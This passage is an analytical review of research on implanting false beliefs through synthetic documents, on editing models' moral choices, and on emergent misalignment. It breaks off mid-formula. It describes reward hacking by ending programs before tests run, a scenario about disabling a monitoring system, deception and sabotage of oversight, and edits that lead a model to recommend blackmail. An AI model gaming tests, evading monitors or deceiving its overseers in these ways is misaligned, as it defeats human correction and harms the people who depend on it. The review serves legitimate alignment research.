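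Slocum and colleagues also tested whether longer reasoning would lead a model to reject implanted falsehoods. They implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, told it to think critically, and used four methods to make it reason for longer. None of the methods consistently reduced belief in the claims. In one response about cakes, the model acknowledged that 350 °F was common advice but still settled on 450 °F. It changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

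The model reasoned usefully for at most about 1,200 tokens before repeating itself. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training may not teach models to question firmly held facts. If so, a model trained to check its own assumptions could be harder to deceive.

Detailed evidence in the conversation reduced belief in the false fact much more than argument did. Belief dropped considerably when a simulated web search returned a full account of the true fact. But a search result supporting the false fact also swayed the unedited model, by a comparable amount for most kinds of fact. The drop may therefore reflect how heavily models rely on search results in general.

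The document-trained model may only be playing a role. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told an unedited model to pretend that a false fact was true, then set up situations in which the false answer would cause harm. The pretending model often abandoned the fact, while the document-trained model kept to it much more often for subtle facts and events before the cutoff. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) still leaves open whether beliefs implanted this way are role-play or depend on context.

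### What the probes detected

To examine the model's internal representations, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 true and false statements that placed real people, companies and other entities in categories. They then applied it to statements about the implanted facts. After document training, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most egregious implanted facts.

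Prompting produced much the same result, even though prompted models often stopped asserting the fact under pressure. This probe alone therefore can't distinguish a deep belief from a shallow one.

A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and also tested 20 topics they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The implanted true facts made it harder for a probe to succeed just by recognising material from the synthetic documents.

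These probes identified most of the implanted false facts. The exceptions were all five facts from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it. For these eight, the probes found no single direction that separated the false claims from genuine knowledge.

A successful probe doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves the claim. Slocum and colleagues found that one such probe relied partly on features associated with normal or conventional things. The synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, so the probe may have been detecting their style.

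### The effect of plausibility

Slocum and colleagues measured plausibility by giving the original model multiple-choice questions and recording the probability it assigned to the false answer. On most tests, this probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between facts in how well document training worked (r² near 0.6). Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted success less well.

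Less plausible facts also needed more varied data. Document training usually began to work between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, but belief in egregious facts kept increasing as more documents were added. One egregious fact was that programmers commonly use an "ignore below" comment to make reviewers skip code. Belief in this fact was 80% when the researchers used 40,000 different documents, but 50% when they repeated 2,000 documents for the same amount of training.

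Slocum and colleagues began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice made training less effective at implanting egregious facts, but training still implanted more plausible ones almost as well as before, even though the model could recognise such documents as false when asked. Training failed at every level of plausibility only when the researchers used chats in which they told the model to pretend that the facts were true. They think the model then learned the claims as part of a role, separate from its usual behaviour.

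These results suggest that resistance to an edit comes in degrees. Few other facts depend on how Roman concrete repairs itself, whereas gravity affects orbits, tides and much of physics. But egregious claims are both less probable and more closely connected to other knowledge, so the experiment can't show which property makes them harder to implant.

### Is the comparison fair to AlphaEdit?

AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage because its developers designed it for short facts with a clear subject and answer, not for stories with many parts. Slocum and colleagues found no good way to divide the stories into such facts. For example, the claim that "the amendment" passed by 52% to 48% doesn't identify which amendment. Adding "Kansas," "abortion" and "2022" makes the subject clearer, but also alters the hidden state that AlphaEdit uses as its key.

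Document training also used far more data, about 20 million tokens of synthetic text per fact, while AlphaEdit used a list of single sentences. Giving AlphaEdit many rewordings of each claim brought no consistent improvement, so more data doesn't seem to be enough to close the gap, at least when the data consists of rewordings.

Slocum and colleagues' implementation of AlphaEdit also seems to differ from the usual one. They protected existing knowledge using 20,000 Wikipedia samples, whereas Fang and colleagues usually used 100,000 facts. They also describe the edited matrix as the "up-projection", the first of the two feed-forward matrices, although AlphaEdit normally edits the second. This may only be an error in the description, but if they did edit the first matrix, the method may have performed worse than it should have.

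A fairer test would implant only the oven temperature with both methods and ask the same questions about its consequences. AlphaEdit would probably still do worse on generality, since even single-fact edits in the ripple-effect tests often failed to change other facts that follow from the edited one. The size of the gap is much less certain.

In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers reduced the rank of the LoRA change from 64 to one. Belief was much weaker after one pass through the documents but strong again after ten. A rank-one change can therefore produce a deep belief, given enough training on varied text. AlphaEdit's poor results must have more to do with how it chooses the change than with low rank.

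### Later tests with facts

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) extended the work to Qwen3-8B. They trained 25 models, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact, and compared them with a single model meant to accept any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained that model on documents about many different facts, with each document's fact in the tag before it.

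On simple questions about facts it had not seen in training, the single model's belief rate rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. It did nearly as well as the separate models on causal questions and Fermi estimates, except for events after the cutoff. But when a user pushed back, the separate models stuck to their facts more often than the single model did, which supports Slocum and colleagues' finding that document training produces robust beliefs.

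Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including famous fictional places and newly invented ones. Models that were each trained on one false fact became worse at telling them apart, although their scores on standard knowledge and mathematics tests hardly changed. This is spillover, because learning one false fact affected judgments about unrelated things.

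They also tried using the tag to change what a model accepted about its own situation, such as whether it was being tested. The tag did not clearly work better than putting the same text in an ordinary prompt. Because they measured only behaviour in this experiment, they don't claim that the model believed these statements.

Researchers using the method have found generality harder to achieve. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) describe models that recalled an implanted fact when asked but ignored it during tasks. Part of the cause may be the precautions Slocum and colleagues took to keep the model from bringing up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations. They mixed in web text and put a special tag before each synthetic document.

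Højmark and Scheurer got their models to use the fact more by removing the tag, and sometimes the web text, and by writing documents that more closely resembled the test tasks. These changes make it harder to tell whether the models apply a fact generally or whether it is only more prominent. As a side effect of the training, between 2% and 10% of responses from gpt-oss-120b, one of their models, could trail off into random text or passages resembling the training documents.

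### Claims about values

Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they tested isolated facts, not beliefs about what is right. Later results on such beliefs are less encouraging. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes training models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The documents changed the attitudes the models expressed when asked directly, but not their behaviour in later tasks. Training on liberal or conservative conversations did change behaviour in such tasks. The two experiments covered different subjects, so the training format may not be the only reason for the difference.

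The clearest conflict with a trained disposition comes from *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026). Jose and Stastny studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing it properly. Models that learn to do this can start behaving badly in unrelated situations. They investigated whether first teaching a model that reward hacking is acceptable could stop the bad behavior from spreading.

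After training on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct expressed this view when asked directly and in related tasks. It also maintained the view under hostile prompts and in debate, so the training had worked by the behavioural tests of belief depth.

Next, they used reinforcement learning to train the model on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, which it could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. They measured misaligned behaviour in simulated conversations and in two scenarios, one of which gave the model a chance to frame a colleague. Higher scores meant worse behaviour. Models that had not seen the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36 after learning to cheat, while models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55.

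The belief therefore failed to prevent the wider misbehaviour, and may have made it worse. By contrast, an instruction in the training prompt that described the cheating as acceptable kept scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat. Telling the model that cheating was acceptable could evidently work during the later training, although training on documents beforehand did not have the same effect.

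In another experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views. Models that later learned to cheat also adopted those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad behaviour in general.

That conclusion fits the results, but other causes could also explain the higher scores. The document-trained models learned to cheat sooner, so they spent more of the later training being rewarded for it. They also behaved worse from the start in a scenario about disabling a monitoring system, although the groups still differed when Jose and Stastny left this scenario out. Whatever the cause, a model can pass the behavioural tests for a belief about values and still respond to later training as if it had never learned that belief.

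## Tests of edited moral judgments and choices

Three studies that edit what a model approves of or chooses to do seem at first to disagree. *CounterMoral* finds that ROME edits to moral judgments mostly fail on rewordings of the action. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single edit can change a model's answers in many scenarios the edit didn't mention. *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (Kai Yi Ji, 2026) shows in very small models that an edit can get a perfect score for changing a moral priority when it has only made the model answer a different question.

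The studies also differ in what their edits contradict. The *CounterMoral* edits contradict, at most, moral leanings learned in pretraining. Huang, Tan and colleagues edit assistant models, so their harmful edits contradict a disposition learned in post-training. Ji trained toy models to follow a simple rule, and the edits contradict that rule.

### Rewording the judgment and rewording the action

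Ripa and Davies used GPT-4 to write about 1,200 edits under four ethical theories. Deontology judges actions by rules, care ethics by relationships and people's needs, virtue ethics by character, and utilitarianism by effects on well-being. For each theory, GPT-4 listed 30 broad actions, such as keeping promises, and about ten specific versions of each. It then paired every action with a conventional judgment and an unusual one. For example, one edit changes what cheating on an exam illustrates from "dishonesty" to "creativity", and another changes what confessing to a mistake demonstrates from "accountability" to "self-incrimination".

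They tested each edit with two kinds of paraphrase. Rewording the relation changes the edited prompt "Stealing from a store is seen as" to "Stealing from a store is considered", and rewording the action changes it to "Shoplifting from a retail outlet is seen as". The table shows percentages for GPT-2 XL across all four theories. SERAC and IKE leave the model's weights unchanged.

| Method | Edited prompt | Reworded relation | Reworded action |
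|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 63 | 18 | 16 |
| ROME | 100 | 79 | 27 |
| SERAC | 100 | 73 | 75 |
| IKE | 100 | 57 | 81 |
| LoRA | 100 | 93 | 86 |

ROME scores differently on the two kinds of paraphrase because it takes its key from the last token of the action, which changes the key when the action is reworded but not when the relation is. CounterFact's paraphrases keep the subject's name, so ROME's 96% on them should be compared with its 79% on reworded relations here, not its 27% on reworded actions.

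Factual edits in RippleEdits carried over much better when the subject was given another name, presumably because the model had already learned that "Prince" and "Prince Roger Nelson" are the same person. An action has no fixed name, and the same act can be described in countless ways, such as "stealing from a store" or "shoplifting from a retail outlet". The model may form quite different hidden states at "store" and "outlet".

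The pattern was the same when MEMIT made 300 edits at once, with scores of 93% on the edited prompts, 80% on reworded relations and 26% on reworded actions. A larger model helped somewhat. On the broad actions alone, ROME scored 30% on reworded actions with GPT-2 XL and 47% with Llama 2 7B.

Ripa and Davies suggest that LoRA did better because moral reasoning is more widely distributed across a model's weights than factual knowledge. The evidence for this is weak, since the missing key already explains ROME's low score. LoRA could also have scored high because the model learned to write "creativity" after almost any description of conduct. Such a model would pass both paraphrase tests, and only a locality test would detect the problem.

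Ripa and Davies's locality test was not sensitive enough to show whether the edits affected neighbouring actions. They first checked whether answers about those actions stayed the same, but every method got an identical score. They then measured the average change in probability, which was 0.0009 for LoRA and 0.0004 for ROME. Such small averages are weak evidence of locality, because a word that had a probability of 0.001 before the edit can't lose more than 0.001, even if the edit eliminates it. Ripa and Davies acknowledge that their method and prompts for locality were limited.

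Many of the edits also had little existing preference to override. Before editing, GPT-2 XL clearly favoured the conventional judgment over the unusual one only in the utilitarian examples. The preference was small for deontology and close to zero for care ethics and virtue ethics. ROME's perfect score on care-ethics prompts therefore shows that it can install a judgment, but not that it can override a moral preference.

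### One edit and many scenarios

Huang, Tan and colleagues call their approach behaviour editing. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, has 1,001 scenarios drawn from ten datasets and divided into three tiers. The first tests whether a model recognises everyday social norms, the second whether it judges fairly clear cases correctly, and the third how it acts in ambiguous dilemmas. Some edits change how the model judges an action, and others change what it says it would do.

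Huang, Tan and colleagues give examples of both harmful and benevolent edits. In the harmful example, the model plays a security guard who sees someone shoplifting, and the edit changes its answer from apprehending the shoplifter and contacting the authorities to blackmailing the shoplifter. In the benevolent example, a soldier has orders to attack a sniper near civilians, and the edit changes the answer from throwing a grenade to stopping the sniper without endangering anyone innocent.

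The main weight-editing tests applied ROME and fine-tuning of selected layers to assistant models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Both methods were highly effective in the edited scenarios, whether the edit was harmful or benevolent. Post-training evidently gave these models little protection against a direct change to a particular choice.

Huang, Tan and colleagues also tested prompt edits, which state the desired behaviour without changing the weights. These had mixed success on the small models and were the only option for 20 proprietary models whose weights the researchers could not change. On the larger models, benevolent instructions worked much better than harmful ones. Claude 3.7, o1 and o3 resisted harmful instructions better than Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o did.

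That resistance doesn't show how the same models would respond to a weight edit. A model can recognise and refuse a harmful instruction in its prompt, but a weight edit gives it no instruction to refuse.

More surprisingly, Huang, Tan and colleagues found that a single harmful weight edit lowered moral accuracy on scenarios outside the edit. Moral accuracy is the percentage of scenarios in which the model's answer matches the dataset's label. It fell across several models and all three tiers, generally by more than it did after prompt edits. The paper shows these drops in bar charts without stating the percentages, so their exact size is unclear.

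This broad shift is a failure of locality by the paper's own definition, because its formal goal requires the edited model to behave exactly as before on every input outside the edit. Huang, Tan and colleagues nevertheless present it as a way to steer a model's overall morality. Their project page for *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* describes a similar result from related work on misuse, where editing one sentence biased against a gender into Llama 3 8B also raised its bias scores for race and religion.

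The edits did not cause a general breakdown. After harmful ROME edits to Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 84.6% on a true-or-false test of whether one sentence follows from another, and from 62.2% to 61.8% on BoolQ. The BoolQ result is less informative because a model could score about 62% by always answering "yes". The reported score on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, was over 99% both before and after the edits. That is implausibly high for a model of this size told to reply with only a number, so the scoring may have been too lenient to detect damage.

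Moral accuracy also depends on labels that people could reasonably dispute. In one ambiguous scenario, the family of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak asks a doctor to end the patient's suffering. The dataset labels refusing as good and euthanasia as bad. Huang, Tan and colleagues attribute the unedited models' lower accuracy in the higher tiers to harder moral reasoning, but accuracy would also fall if the models' answers differed from disputable labels like this one.

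They also found that judgments about justice and virtue were the most sensitive to editing, while those about deontology were more robust. This difference may come from the questions more than the ethical theories, since the datasets for these topics ask for judgments in different formats. *CounterMoral* shows no matching pattern. On reworded actions, ROME scored 28% for virtue ethics and 30% for deontology.

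### Substituting one question for another

An edited model may have lower moral accuracy because its priorities changed, but other changes can produce the same score. Ji's experiments show this problem clearly because the models are small enough that every step can be followed.

Ji trained 12 small classifiers to recommend keeping a promise whenever doing so conflicted with helping more people. For example, suppose a community group can run only one workshop. It has promised to run one that would serve two people, but another, which it has not promised, would serve five. The classifiers could also answer two factual questions, "Which option keeps the promise?" and "Which option helps more people?"

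Each classifier receives the text of the options, x, and a separate signal, e, that identifies the question. It computes scores for A and B as

f(x, e) = V tanh(Wₓx + Wₑe + a) + c

The matrix Wₑ has one column for each question, and the signal simply selects one of them. The edit overwrites the column for "Which option should the group choose?" with a copy of the column for "Which option helps more people?" It changes nothing else, so for any pair of workshops

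edited score for the choice question = original score for the benefit question

The edited model recommends the workshop for five whether it is listed as Option B or Option A. Ji counted a success only if the model chose the larger group in both orders, and this strict score rose from 0% to 100%. All 12 models still answered both factual questions perfectly and chose correctly when the promised workshop was the larger one. Random changes of the same size produced a strict score of only 0.28%.

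The edited models don't weigh a promise against anything, although by these measures the edit had cleanly changed their priorities from promises to benefits. When asked what the group should do, they answer as if asked which number is bigger. Ji calls this task substitution.

Ji then scored the same answers against a more demanding target, under which a model should keep the promise if the other workshop would help only one or two more people, but choose the other workshop if it would help at least three more.

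| Promised workshop | Other workshop | Gap | Target choice | Edited model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 people | 5 people | 3 | Help 5 | Help 5 |
| 4 people | 5 people | 1 | Keep the promise | Help 5 |

The edited models scored 100% on large gaps and 0% on small ones. Ji had not designed the edit for this target, so the low score is not a fair measure of the best possible edit. The result does show that the original test could not distinguish a model whose priorities had changed from one that was answering a different question, because choosing the larger group was the right answer in every conflict.

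### Changing how much a promise counts

A second experiment tried to change the trade-off itself. Ji trained six small transformers to read a description and identify the number of people helped and the type of commitment (none, an ordinary promise or a formal pledge). A separate part of the model then gave each activity a score:

score = number of people helped + weight of the commitment

After training, the weights were about 12.04 for a promise and 24.07 for a pledge. The test cases had gaps of at most six people, so a model that read the text correctly would always keep its commitment. Ji changed the weights to 2.5 and 4.5.

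After the edit, an ordinary promise to help three people scores 5.5, so the model should keep it if the alternative helps five people but break it if the alternative helps six. A formal pledge to help three people scores 7.5, so the model should keep it if the alternative helps six people but break it if the alternative helps eight. One of the edited models made these four choices in both option orders. The unedited model had kept the commitment in all four cases.

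Ji compared this edit with task substitution. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models made the target choice in both orders.

| | Promise, gap 1–2: keep | Promise, gap 3–6: break | Pledge, gap 1–4: keep | Pledge, gap 5–6: break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 91.7 | 8.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Both weights changed | 91.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.3 |
| Task substitution | 0.0 | 100.0 | 16.7 | 83.3 |

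The two edits have identical scores in the large-gap columns and differ only in the small-gap columns. The remaining failures with pledges occurred because two of the six models sometimes misread a room number as the number of people. A model can therefore have the intended priority and still make the wrong choice because it gets a fact wrong.

The edit also changed a comparison it wasn't meant to affect. A formal pledge to help three people and an ordinary promise to help five now both score 7.5. The model breaks such ties by choosing whichever option comes first.

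An earlier experiment shows that a model's priority can also seem to change when an edit makes the model worse at judging which option helps more people. Ji used a single step of ordinary gradient training to edit simple classifiers towards helping more people. At one edit size, the models chose the larger group in 97.9% of conflicts, but their accuracy in identifying the larger group fell from 100% to 85.2%. When asked to compare an option for one person with an option for two, one edited model answered that the first helped more people.

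These results show what a test needs to separate, but they are weak evidence about large language models. Ji built the second model so that one number represents the weight of a promise, and Llama 3 has no such labelled number. Ji also tried to prepare small language models for a test in which a separate AI agent would have to find the edit on its own, but none of the three attempts trained the models reliably enough to proceed. In the best attempt, models trained on the demanding target chose the larger group in 55.6% of large-gap cases and kept the promise in 66.7% of small-gap cases.

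### Changed priorities or a bias toward one answer

Did the edits to BehaviorBench models change the models' priorities? Many of the scenarios offer two actions labelled A and B, and the datasets are balanced, so the good action is A about half the time. Suppose an unedited model answers 90 of 100 such questions correctly. A harmful edit could then lower its score in several ways:

- If the model now always answers A, it scores about 50.
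- If it answers as though the question were "Which action is worse?", it scores about 10.
- If it now puts personal gain above honesty, it should change its answer only where the two conflict. If 30 of the questions involve that conflict, and the model had 27 of them right, it loses those 27 and its score falls to 63.

A bias toward one letter can't push the score far below 50% on balanced questions, so a much lower score would rule out that explanation. It could still come from task substitution or from answers too garbled to count. Questions about whether an action is wrong have the same problem, because a model that approves of everything gets 50% if half the actions are wrong.

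Such a bias is plausible because a harmful edit to a judgment teaches the model to give an approving answer where it used to give a disapproving one, and the model could learn that answer without learning any reason for it. The overlap formula suggests that a ROME edit might then spread to other questions from the same dataset. These questions often share their instructions and much of their wording, so their keys may overlap with the edited key even when their moral content is unrelated.

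Ji describes an edit to an image-recognition model that introduced a bias which could be mistaken for better recognition. The edit only doubled the odds assigned to small bottles, cups and bowls in one part of the detector, so an object with a confidence of 0.20 moved to 0.33 and passed the cut-off of 0.25. The number of these objects the model found rose from 3 to 9 out of 43, but false detections also rose from 15 to 24. Ji reproduced the result exactly by adjusting the original model's scores without changing its weights.

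Some of Huang, Tan and colleagues' evidence counts against a simple bias towards particular answer words or letters. Edited Llama 3 8B kept its accuracy on the true-or-false sentence test, so the edits had not made it favour one of those words everywhere. The researchers measured the proprietary models' moral accuracy with open questions, which have no answer letters to favour. But they edited those models through prompts, so the results can't establish what the weight edits did.

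The results suggest that one weight edit can disturb an assistant model's moral answers well beyond the edited scenario. It is unknown whether the edit changes what the model treats as important. The paper doesn't report how often the edited models chose option A, whether they chose the same action when the options were swapped, or how they answered factual questions about the scenarios. It also doesn't compare the blackmail edit with a morally neutral edit of the same size, such as teaching the model that Michael Jordan played baseball. If that edit lowered moral accuracy as much, the moral content of the blackmail edit could not be the cause.

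This reading also removes most of the apparent disagreement with *CounterMoral*. Its paraphrase test requires the model to produce one particular new word, whereas a small shift in probability may be enough to change the answer to a two-option question. If a model favours the honest action by 52% to 48%, a shift of three percentage points reverses its answer. An edit can therefore change close decisions elsewhere even if it is too narrow to make the model produce "creativity" for another description of cheating.

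### A decisive test on an aligned model

Ji proposes a test whose safeguards would also suit a larger assistant model. The editor would commit to an edit and predict which choices it should change before anyone scored the final cases. The test would include new settings and wordings, and it would count a choice only if the model made it in both option orders. The edit would be allowed to lower accuracy on factual questions, accuracy on cases where both policies agree, and the rate of keeping promises at small gaps by at most five percentage points each. Random edits of the same size would show how much any disturbance changes the answers.

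A test on an aligned model should use an edit that contradicts a disposition the model reliably showed before the edit. Suppose an assistant is honest with a shop's customers about refund deadlines, and an edit is meant to make it mislead them only when honesty would cost the shop more than £500. The possible changes then lead to different results.

| What the edit changed | Choice after the options swap places | Answers about the facts | Choices as the cost rises |
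|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for a letter | A different action | May favour the same letter | No clear pattern |
| Which question the model answers | The same action | Correct | Misleads at every cost |
| Ability to read the situation | Varies | More errors | Irregular |
| Priority given to honesty | The same action | Correct | Misleads only above £500 |

Only the last column shows whether the edited model is answering a different question or has changed its priorities. BehaviorBench can't provide the data for that column because its scenarios set one good action against one bad action without varying the stakes.

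The test should also go beyond two-option questions. The assistant could write replies to customers who never use the words "refund deadline", including some who ask about hotel cancellations or overdue library books. If it misleads customers about refunds only above £500, and is as honest as before about library books, the edit has altered one priority in one setting. If it starts misleading library users too, the edit has weakened honesty more generally, even if every answer about refunds is exactly what the editor wanted.

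## Experiments on narrow training that changes general behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The fault contradicts the model's post-trained disposition to help people without harming them, and so does the bad behaviour elsewhere. The experiments use gradient training instead of computed edits like ROME's, but some of them change very few weights, and one compares a broad change with a narrow change that teaches the same fault.

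### The effect and its range

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result and extended it to incorrect answers in eight other areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Training on incorrect answers in each area caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers to the same questions did not. When a user asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its first suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

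Wang and colleagues repeated the emergent misalignment fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. This version had no safety training to lose, so a loss of safety training can't fully explain emergent misalignment. Neither can elasticity, the proposed pull back towards pretrained behaviour.

Broader misalignment also appeared when reinforcement learning was used to reward a reasoning model for bad answers. A reward is only a number, so the model had no malicious text to copy. But when models learned to exploit flaws in real coding tasks, deception and sabotage of oversight increased without the broader misalignment.

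Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues ran the experiment closest to an edit against a trained disposition, reported in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*. They trained models to stop refusing requests in one area, such as cybersecurity, and found that this too could cause misalignment in other areas.

### How small the change can be

Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed that emergent misalignment doesn't require a large change to the weights. They produced it with a rank-one LoRA adapter, which has the same form as a ROME edit. In a later post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, the group trained three kinds of change at layer 24 of a 48-layer chat model: a rank-32 adapter, a rank-one adapter and a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers added to the hidden state for every input. All three could make the model broadly misaligned.

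Single-layer adapters worked best in layers 20 to 28. In layers 29 to 31, training sometimes taught the model to give bad medical advice without affecting its other answers, but the model gave that advice much less often. Rank-one adapters in later layers didn't work.

### Forcing the change to stay narrow

After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. The researchers then looked for a way to train it to give bad medical advice without also making its general answers misaligned.

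Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data did not produce a model that gave bad medical advice without becoming broadly misaligned. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. At a twelfth, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

What worked was a direct penalty on changes outside medicine:

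1. GPT-4o rewrote each medical example as a closely matching one on another subject, such as finance, with a good answer and a bad one.
2. During fine-tuning, the researchers measured how far the model's predictions on these examples had moved from the original chat model's, using KL divergence.
3. They trained the model to minimise this divergence, multiplied by a large coefficient, together with its ordinary loss on the bad medical advice.

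The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. Even a rank-one change to the weights can therefore teach the model to give bad medical advice without making it misaligned more generally.

| | General solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers to medical questions | About 60% | Up to 65% |
| Misaligned answers to general questions | About 40% | 0% |
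| Lowest loss on the medical training data | Lower | Higher |
| Size of the change at that lowest loss | Smaller | Usually larger |
| Rise in loss when noise is added | Slower | Faster |

To compare loss and norm (the overall length of a learned change) fairly, the researchers multiplied each change by a range of factors and measured the training loss at each. Even at its best norm, the narrow solution fitted the medical data less well than the general one.

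The noise test replaced each learned change x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random and at right angles to x. At ε = 0.6, for example, the result is 80% of x plus 60% of y. As ε increased, the loss rose faster for the narrow solution in all three setups.

Finally, they removed the penalty from narrowly trained models and continued training on the medical data. Both the steering vectors and the adapters moved to the general solution, and the models became broadly misaligned.

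This last result is the strongest evidence that training favours the general solution. If the narrow solution had fit the medical data equally well, training should not have moved the model away from it after the penalty was removed. The difference in loss is weaker evidence because, as a commenter on the post pointed out, an additional penalty should make the model fit the medical data less well.

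Training for many passes on very few examples, about four for a rank-one adapter, also kept the fault narrow. The resulting models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

### Why the general solution might fit better

It is surprising that general misalignment helps a model give bad medical advice. In the discussion below the post, the researchers suggest that a narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and that even slight uncertainty about this raises the training loss a lot. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the target text, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many small improvements.

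Suppose a general model always gives the target answer a probability of 0.8. Its average loss is 0.22. A narrow model gives the target answer 0.9 on 95% of the questions, but fails to classify the other 5% as medical and gives the target answer only 0.01 on those. Its average loss is 0.33, even though it does better on 95% of the questions. The researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why the model has a single internal direction that produces so many kinds of bad behaviour.

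Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrow solutions by changing how the learning rate rose and fell during training. None of the schedules they tried (29, according to the conference version) produced a model that fitted the narrow data equally well and was better aligned elsewhere. They tested only one model and one subject, but the result suggests that ordinary training is unlikely to reach the narrow solution by accident.

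### The persona account

Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to features, learned in pretraining, that represent types of character. A model trained on many stories and arguments can predict what a malicious speaker would say on almost any subject. If fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model represent its replies as coming from such a speaker, its answers on other subjects should get worse too.

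They tested this with a sparse autoencoder that split the hidden states at GPT-4o's middle layer into 2.1 million features:

1. They ran the model on the same questions before and after fine-tuning and found the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most.
2. They added each feature's direction to the original model's hidden states to see whether its answers became misaligned.
3. They subtracted the direction in the misaligned models to see whether their behaviour improved.
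4. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects and examined the texts that activated them.

The feature that the researchers named "toxic persona" had the strongest influence on misalignment. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It was active in every misaligned model they examined, and it sometimes revealed a problem before tests of the model's answers did.

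The researchers selected the ten features partly for their ability to steer the model, so that ability alone is unsurprising. The same feature also became active after training on such different faults, which is more informative. The text that reasoning models write before answering provides some evidence too. After reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, the models sometimes called themselves a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT" in that text.

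### Distance from the training data

A rival explanation is that the spread depends mainly on how similar a new prompt is to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded the original model's hidden states for the narrow training data and for 822 other prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 score how evil its answers were. Answers tended to be more evil when the prompt's hidden state was closer to the training data's average. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the mean rank correlation between this distance and the evil score was −0.73, compared with only −0.07 before fine-tuning.

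The published plots average up to 20 prompts at a time, which hides variation between individual prompts. The main results use whichever layer gave the best correlation. Open-ended prompts, which leave more room for an evil answer, also tended to be closer to the three advice datasets. Open-endedness doesn't explain the result for insecure code, where it was not strongly linked to distance.

Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data but not its content. For example, one version of the medical data was a conversation about blood donation, and another was a Python function that answered the same question. Training on code caused 52.5% less misalignment on average than training on advice. Similarly, *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that misalignment appears more readily when the training and test prompts have a similar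 underlying structure.

The two accounts conflict most clearly over whether all these models share one misalignment direction. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from models trained on bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between the medical and insecure-code directions was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. However, these directions are average differences between hidden states, and Wang and colleagues' features come from a sparse autoencoder in a different model. The medical and insecure-code models could share a feature that doesn't dominate the average difference.

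Li and colleagues also found that instructing the model to act as an evil character affected its responses regardless of how far the prompts were from the training data. This is good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't cause a complete switch of persona, but it could still activate a persona feature more strongly for some prompts than for others.

Both accounts may also overstate how stable the effect is. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples could restore a misaligned model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports similarly fast recovery at first, but attributes most of that recovery to a difference in length between the good and bad training answers. Once the lengths matched, models could switch back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour as the training data changed.

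### How traits spread in reinforcement learning

A model trained with reinforcement learning can learn a separate method for each task or one strategy that works on many. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij et al., 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total amount of computation, favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will reward and does that, whatever the task.

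*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, uses a toy model that shows how this could happen. In each environment, the expected reward is

p·r + (1 − p)·l

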